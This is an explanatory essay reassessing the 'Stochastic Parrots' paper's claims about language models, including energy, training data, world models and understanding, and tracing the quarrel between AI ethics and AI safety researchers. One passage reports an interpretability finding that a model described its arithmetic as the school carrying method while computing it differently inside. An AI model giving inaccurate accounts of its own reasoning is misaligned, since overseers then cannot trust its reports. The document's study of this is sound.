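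Bender and colleagues suspected that running a model might eventually use more energy than training it, but they had no figures. Patterson's team cited an Nvidia estimate that 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning computing already went to running models. A single request uses little energy, and Google reported in August 2025 that the median text request to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours. Total demand depends on billions of such requests, and on longer tasks that use far more.

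The evidence therefore supports the paper's concern about fast-growing demand and the environmental impact of running models, but it does not justify judging a model's environmental harm by its parameter count.

Patterson's team also partly answered the paper's fairness argument that people in poorer countries suffer from climate change while English speakers get the benefits of large models. GShard, which translates 100 languages into English, improved translation for all kinds of languages, and it helped those with little training text, such as Yoruba, more than it helped Spanish. Large models can therefore benefit people whom earlier technology served badly, but the translation scores don't show whether those benefits make up for the environmental damage.

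### Training data

Later research confirmed the paper's warning that filtering web text with a list of banned words would silence some minorities. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), by Dodge, Sap and colleagues, examined the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, Google's filtered collection of web text. It found that the corpus's list of banned words had removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6 percent of those in white American English. This is much more direct evidence than Bender and colleagues had when they made the prediction.

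The paper's advice on documentation had less effect. Developers kept collecting far more text than anyone could describe by hand, and many stopped publishing details of it. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and newly included companies.

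Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This summary is much less thorough than the documentation Bender and colleagues wanted.

### Does a language model have a model of the world?

Bender and colleagues denied that a language model's text is based on "any model of the world". They inferred this from how developers train such models. Researchers have since tested this claim by looking inside the models.

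In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, with an error rate of about 0.01 percent on one set of games. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out the position of the discs from the model's internal activity, and it was right about 98 percent of the time.

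A probe might pick up information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal activity to represent a different board. Its predictions changed to moves that were legal on the new board. This worked even for positions that could not occur in a real game, which the model could not have memorised. A system trained only to predict sequences of moves had therefore built a representation of the board and used it to make its predictions.

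Othello has only 64 squares and strict rules, and models of messier domains can be much worse. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained a model on New York taxi journeys for *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). The model nearly always gave valid directions, but the street map implied by its answers included impossible roads, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers added detours.

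Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has found similar representations in a commercial product. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated an internal representation of Texas, then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered "Sacramento". When writing rhyming verse, the model often selected a possible rhyme before it began the line.

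The same study gives reasons for caution. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. But internally, it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. The researchers also said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

These experiments refute the claim that a language model cannot have any model of the world. They don't show how complete or reliable such a model is on a given subject, and the taxi experiment shows that good answers alone can't establish this.

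### Beyond predicting text

"Stochastic Parrots" defines language models as systems "trained on string prediction tasks". That description covers GPT-3 as OpenAI first released it, but leaves out much of how companies train current models.

The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) uses GPT-2 to show how a model trained only to predict text differs from current ones. Asked "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the phrase as if it came from a history book and made up the history. Developers now train models further to follow instructions. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training strengthens those that earn a high score. The score may depend on whether a person prefers the response, the answer to a sum is correct, or a program works.

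GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, so some of its failure is due to weakness rather than the lack of later training. Every language model still produces text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and one reader objected that later training only shifts the probabilities. But the shifted probabilities reflect which responses succeeded as well as which words tend to follow each other, and this matters for the paper's argument.

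Bender and Koller's octopus argument covered only systems that learn from text alone, and they accepted that photographs, records of successful conversations or program tests could teach a system something about meaning. Many current models learn from images, and reinforcement learning can supply the other two kinds of information. Even if the argument was right about GPT-3, it would need changes to apply to these models.

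Models can also now do things that are hard to explain as haphazard stitching. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to the article, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described a heavily AI-assisted proof by Buckmaster and Alpöge that infinite speeds can arise even without the outside force.

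Bender has made a stronger claim than the paper did. She said in a lecture at Harvey Mudd College that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking one a question to consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy (The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*). Taken literally, this cannot be true of a long proof that a checker would reject for a single wrong step. She may have meant that developers train models to produce plausible text, so any truth is a by-product. That is a reasonable description of GPT-3, but not of a model that developers have rewarded for correct answers.

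The proofs do not show that the agents understood what a fluid is. A proof checker can verify a proof about fluids without understanding them, and formal mathematics may be the subject in which a system can get furthest by manipulating symbols. Bender and colleagues allowed for this when they wrote that language models succeed at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". But if those tasks include solving a famous open problem, we can infer much less about what a model can do from its lack of understanding than readers of the paper might have expected.

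### Intent and meaning

The other two denials are harder to test. Some leaders in AI have responded to the claim that a language model has no communicative intent by saying that people also repeat what they hear. Bender answers in WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* that people reuse phrases "because they're meaningful to us" and because they have something to communicate.

Choosing a rhyme in advance shows that a model can plan its words, but planning a line of verse is different from wanting to inform a reader. A model trained by reinforcement learning may pursue a goal through many steps, such as fixing a program until it passes its tests. Whether it could also intend to communicate depends partly on whether intentions require beliefs, desires or consciousness, and philosophers disagree about that.

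In a footnote, the paper suggests the more practical test of whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Accountability depends on laws, contracts and company policy, so looking inside the model cannot settle this, and this part of the paper's argument does not depend on whether the model understands anything. A much more capable model could still give false medical advice for which nobody took responsibility.

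The Anthropic study offers some evidence against the paper's claim that language models work without reference to meaning. When the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same internal features were active in all three languages, so the model was evidently using something more general than the patterns of one language. Whether this amounts to understanding depends on the definition of meaning, which the experiment cannot settle. People who think meaning lies in how concepts relate to each other would regard these features as a large part of understanding, while those who think it requires a direct link to the world could reply that the features still came largely from text.

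One defence of the phrase "stochastic parrot" is to apply it more narrowly. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. On that view, a result from thousands of agents working with a proof checker is weak evidence about a language model on its own. The post *on flocks*, from the AI blog Cybernetic Forests, makes a similar argument. Its author is "stepping back" from the parrot metaphor for systems of agents and prefers to call them "stochastic flocks".

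The narrower use of "stochastic parrot" fits the definition that Bender and colleagues gave in 2021. In this sense, the phrase describes one component of the products people now use, and companies have trained that component to do more than predict text.

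## What did the dispute do to relations between AI ethics and AI safety?

Gebru, Mitchell and Bender belong to the AI ethics community, which studies discrimination, labour, accountability and other problems with AI systems in use. The separate AI safety community works mainly on keeping increasingly capable AI under human control and preventing catastrophe. The two communities were already on poor terms when Gebru left Google. Her exit gave them a possible common cause against a powerful company, but few people in AI safety seem to have taken it up. By 2023 Gebru was one of the best-known critics of AI safety.

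### Relations before December 2020

At the start of 2020, people usually described the split as one between "near-term" problems, such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy, and "long-term" ones, such as AI that surpasses humans. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reported hostility on both sides. Some near-term researchers called the long-term worries overblown and a distraction from real problems, while some long-term researchers thought their own problems were far more important than everyone else's. In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had written of "two seemingly separate communities" and proposed ways to bring them together. A summary of Prunkl and Whittlestone's work in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* called the division "sore and contentious".

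Prunkl and Whittlestone thought time was a poor way to divide the field. They considered separately how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A biased algorithm in use today, for example, could entrench inequality for generations. The worry about "value-lock" in the Stochastic Parrots paper also concerns the lasting effects of existing technology.

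The camps also failed to address each other's arguments. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

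A month after Gebru's exit, *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) suggested borrowing a legal idea, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Researchers could then cooperate on particular projects without settling which risks mattered most.

### How the safety community reacted

Few reactions from AI safety researchers are on public record. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's sister company, had signed the protest letter by 8 December 2020, according to a BBC report quoted in Mind Matters' *Google's Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020). DeepMind employed safety researchers, but the report did not identify the signatories' fields.

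On the day Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, a Google employee published *Google's Ethical AI team and AI Safety* on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers. The employee had waited since Gebru's exit for someone to discuss what it meant for AI safety, and complained that "still no one has actually written about it".

The paper's concern about energy did not persuade the employee, who still thought the dismissals were bad for safety. The employee reasoned that making a powerful AI safe would probably take extra time or reduce its performance, so a manager with a deadline would resist. Someone inside the company would therefore need the technical skill and authority to insist on safety. An ethics team was the natural candidate, and Google had just removed both leaders of its ethics team.

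One commenter who worked at Microsoft doubted that ethics teams would play this role, because Microsoft's leaders worried that AI would be biased or make mistakes, whereas people on LessWrong worried that it would be too good at pursuing the wrong objective. Someone replied that these were versions of the same problem, because a system that makes mistakes also fails to do what its designers want. Other readers disliked the subject. One explained the post's poor reception by calling the events "the focus of a current battle in the culture war", and another preferred to "avert my eyes". The employee concluded that people were staying silent for fear of sounding political.

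After Google dismissed Mitchell, a post titled *Google's ethics is alarming* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and its donors have funded much of AI safety. The post called Google's conduct "a worst-case scenario in terms of AI Safety governance" and complained that even effective altruists were neglecting it. Two commenters found the post one-sided. One objected that it left out Google's claim that Gebru had offered to resign. The other objected that it ignored Gebru's email to colleagues and Google's allegation that Mitchell had shared company correspondence with outsiders. A third commenter felt "very conflicted" because they wanted Google's researchers to feel free to speak out but doubted that the ethics team's founders were the right people for the job.

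In the two posts and their comments, at least two people saw the dismissals as a safety problem and many of their readers were reluctant to join in, but this is too small a sample to show what most safety researchers thought.

### Shared risks and "underclaiming"

The two communities continued to study some of the same risks. In December 2021, Weidinger and colleagues listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, a survey led by DeepMind. The first group concerned discrimination and abusive language, which they traced largely to training data that contains harmful text and overrepresents some social groups. Another concerned people who deliberately use language models to do harm. Both subjects were central to the Stochastic Parrots paper. DeepMind, Google's sister company, published this much longer list of similar dangers a year after Google had ordered that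 paper withdrawn.

Samuel Bowman (2021), then a language-technology researcher at New York University, also tried to connect the communities in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*. He cited the Stochastic Parrots paper on present harms and the damage done by hype, but he thought critics of language models were making a serious mistake. He argued that researchers often overcorrected for hype and described models as weaker than they were. Many did so by testing old models. BERT, for example, did slightly worse than chance on one test of common sense, but a newer model with a similar design scored 96 percent.

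Bowman argued that this would backfire. A company that sees its system working well has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Underestimating models would also leave society unprepared for more capable ones, including any that might escape human control. He noted that safety researchers were focusing more and more on language models but had little contact with the people who studied language technology.

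Bowman also criticised one passage in the Stochastic Parrots paper, where Bender and her co-authors cited poor test results as evidence that language models do not understand language. At least some of those results came from a test whose makers had used weaker models to filter the questions. If you remove the questions that one model answers correctly, similar models will also score badly, whatever their general ability, so Bowman was right that such scores are weak evidence about understanding. His objection does not apply to the test on which BERT's score fell to chance after researchers balanced out telltale words, because they had not selected questions that a model got wrong.

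Bowman accepted that hype was also a problem, probably worst in advertising and the media. But his warning about credibility has become more important as models have improved, because users can now see them do things that the phrase "stochastic parrot" seems to rule out.

### Gebru's case against effective altruism

The quarrel became much more public at the end of 2022. Gebru's essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Wired, 2022) appeared on 30 November, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed earlier that month, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors.

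Gebru argued that people who said they wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe were speeding up the development of harmful AI. Wealthy backers had founded OpenAI to build artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any intellectual task, that would benefit humanity. In pursuit of that goal, OpenAI built GPT-3 and set off a race to make larger models. Gebru also wrote that "research priorities follow the funding". Anthropic, which calls itself a safety company, had raised $704 million the year before, mostly from donors linked to effective altruism. A workshop on AI safety at a leading conference was offering $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, a sum Gebru had not seen in any academic field.

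Gebru's best evidence is the history of OpenAI and Anthropic, which both began with a commitment to safety and went on to build some of the most powerful models in the world. But her own examples also suggest that ordinary commercial rivalry would produce the same behavior, even without donors who feared an apocalypse. Meta, which Gebru did not link to effective altruism, built Galactica, a model whose public demonstration ended after three days because researchers had got it to produce dangerous nonsense. She also wrote that OpenAI had dropped a restriction on sharing realistic faces after a competitor mocked such measures as "paternalistic".

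When someone reposted Gebru's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the first commenter proposed a database of misinformation about the movement. Another opposed the database as a waste of time and dismissed essays like Gebru's as "obviously dumb, bad-faith hit-pieces". A third, more sympathetic commenter thought Gebru was wrong to say that rich investors had captured effective altruism, but added that the best way to prove her wrong would be to work on the harms she described, such as exploited data workers and automated propaganda.

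### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first sentence warned that "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks". The supporting footnote listed sources alphabetically, starting with the Stochastic Parrots paper, and included Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the DeepMind survey.

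Gebru was astonished, because the paper had warned against claiming that language models have such intelligence. "They basically say the opposite of what we say", she wrote in a post quoted by ForkLog. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter treated "questionable ideas as a given" and presented AI in a way that benefited the institute's supporters. Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

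On 31 March the paper's four listed authors published a joint reply. They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarking, which they had suggested in 2021, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, Fox Business reported in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They thought the urgent dangers were the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. A summary on DAIR's website, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, attributed the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

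The authors had good reason to object to the citation. "Stochastic Parrots" supports the claim that language models carry serious risks, but it rejects describing them as intelligent and does not discuss loss of control. Still, "the opposite" is too strong, because the letter's signatories also warned of propaganda and lost jobs, and asked for independent audits, new regulators and legal liability for harm. Much of that would serve the transparency and accountability the authors wanted.

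The deeper disagreement was about responsibility. The authors feared that talk of powerful digital minds would shift blame from companies to machines. That is a real danger when a company can excuse its product's behaviour as unpredictable. But a company can be legally responsible for a system it cannot control, so holding companies accountable does not remove the safety researchers' worry. The description "human-competitive" was also easier to dispute in 2023 than it is now that AI agents have solved famous problems in mathematics.

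### TESCREAL

Gebru then developed her criticism into a theory with the philosopher Émile P. Torres. In 2023 they coined TESCREAL for what they regard as a bundle of connected ideologies: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, as DAIR's *TESCREAL* page explains. The first four involve using technology to transform human beings, spread into space or create superhuman intelligence. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, which tries to improve people's reasoning. Longtermists think the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

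In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", also led the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argued that racist, sexist and other discriminatory attitudes had survived among people trying to build AGI, and that these people used the language of safety to avoid accountability.

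*Against TESCREALISM*, a blog post, objects that critics can discredit anything by grouping it arbitrarily with bad things. The movements do share members and donors, and several of the labels fit Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two founders of AI safety, so the grouping is not entirely arbitrary. But the history of an idea does not show whether it is true, and many people accept one of these ideas without the others. Someone who finds transhumanism repellent, for example, can still worry about losing control of AI.

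Gebru and Torres also argue, independently of this history, that nobody could specify all the tests AGI must pass, because it would have no defined set of uses. Engineers can test a speech-recognition system because they know what it is for and under what conditions people will use it. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, treats this problem of "undefined" applications as central to the paper. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks rather than AGI.

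Safety researchers can accept most of this reasoning. In his survey of catastrophic risks, Bowman also warned that developers may be unable to tell how a highly capable model will behave in a new setting. Some safety campaigners have reached a similar conclusion about what not to build. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. More than 134,000 people have signed it. The institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 warns of "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", a complaint Gebru and her co-authors had made in their reply to the institute's pause letter.

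These could form the basis of the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas proposed, but the reasons still differ, and in 2026 Gebru was still calling for science free of corporate and military incentives.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms is partly testable. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. All then rated their concern about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Whichever headlines they read,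 participants were more concerned about these problems than about catastrophe.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, treats this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured what individuals worried about soon after reading headlines. Gebru's main complaint was about where donors send their money and what researchers then study, and a charity with a fixed budget has to choose. The experiments didn't test such choices, which governments and newspapers may also face.

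Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting movement. People tend to avoid thinking about death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. The finding makes it less likely that extinction warnings have distracted the public from present harms.

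### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide among researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 about safety or ethics. The two fields were almost equal, with 2,874 papers purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics, and 609 about both. Safety had not crowded out ethics, at least at these conferences, although the count doesn't show what ethics researchers would have done with more money.

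Roytburg and Miller then looked at who had written papers together and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community, compared with roughly half if authors had chosen partners at random. A few people and papers provided most of the links between the fields. Five percent of papers accounted for more than 85 percent of these links, and removing the 400 best-connected authors from the data raised the share of collaborations within one community to 90.7 percent.

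The headline figure of 83.1 percent probably exaggerates the separation between the fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used keywords from both. The study also reports that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' stayed within their own field. These two figures give 83.1 percent overall only if every collaboration counts as safety, ethics or a link between them, so the calculation must either leave out authors who used both sets of keywords or assign each of them to one field. Keywords are also a crude guide to what someone works on, and specialists in any field tend to write with their own colleagues.

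AI ethics and AI safety overlap more in the problems they study than in who writes their papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) analysed 3,555 papers and found that ethics researchers concentrated on injustice and tangible harms, while safety researchers tried to anticipate risks from more capable systems. But both groups worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

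### How much the exit mattered

Neither study compares collaboration before and after December 2020, so any judgement about the effect of Gebru's exit must be based on the sequence of events. Researchers were already accusing each other of distraction and neglect before the exit, so it did not create the divide. It did not immediately start an open fight either, as the safety posts of early 2021 were mostly sympathetic to Gebru or wary of the subject.

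The dispute probably increased distrust of research that companies pay for. By the end of December 2020, Wired's opinion piece *Timnit Gebru's Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* had argued that such research could "never be divorced from the realities of power". Schwab (2021) took up the same theme in *Timnit Gebru's ouster shows how Big Tech dominates AI ethics*. AI safety was an obvious next target for this distrust, because companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind employed many of its researchers and a few rich donors supported much of the rest. In her 2022 essay, Gebru applied to those donors the lesson many people had drawn from her treatment at Google.

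The exit also made Gebru and the paper famous, which may be why the pause letter cited the paper. But other events did more to turn a disagreement among researchers into a public quarrel. By the time Bowman wrote in 2021, one foundation alone had given more than $200 million to research on catastrophic AI risks. FTX's collapse then drew attention to effective altruism's donors, ChatGPT made millions of people care about language models, and the pause letter prompted the paper's authors to respond.

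Some version of the quarrel would therefore probably have happened even if Gebru had stayed at Google. Bender worked at a university and could have answered the letter anyway. But Gebru and Mitchell would have found it harder to sign a reply attacking the AI industry's profit motive while working for one of its largest companies.
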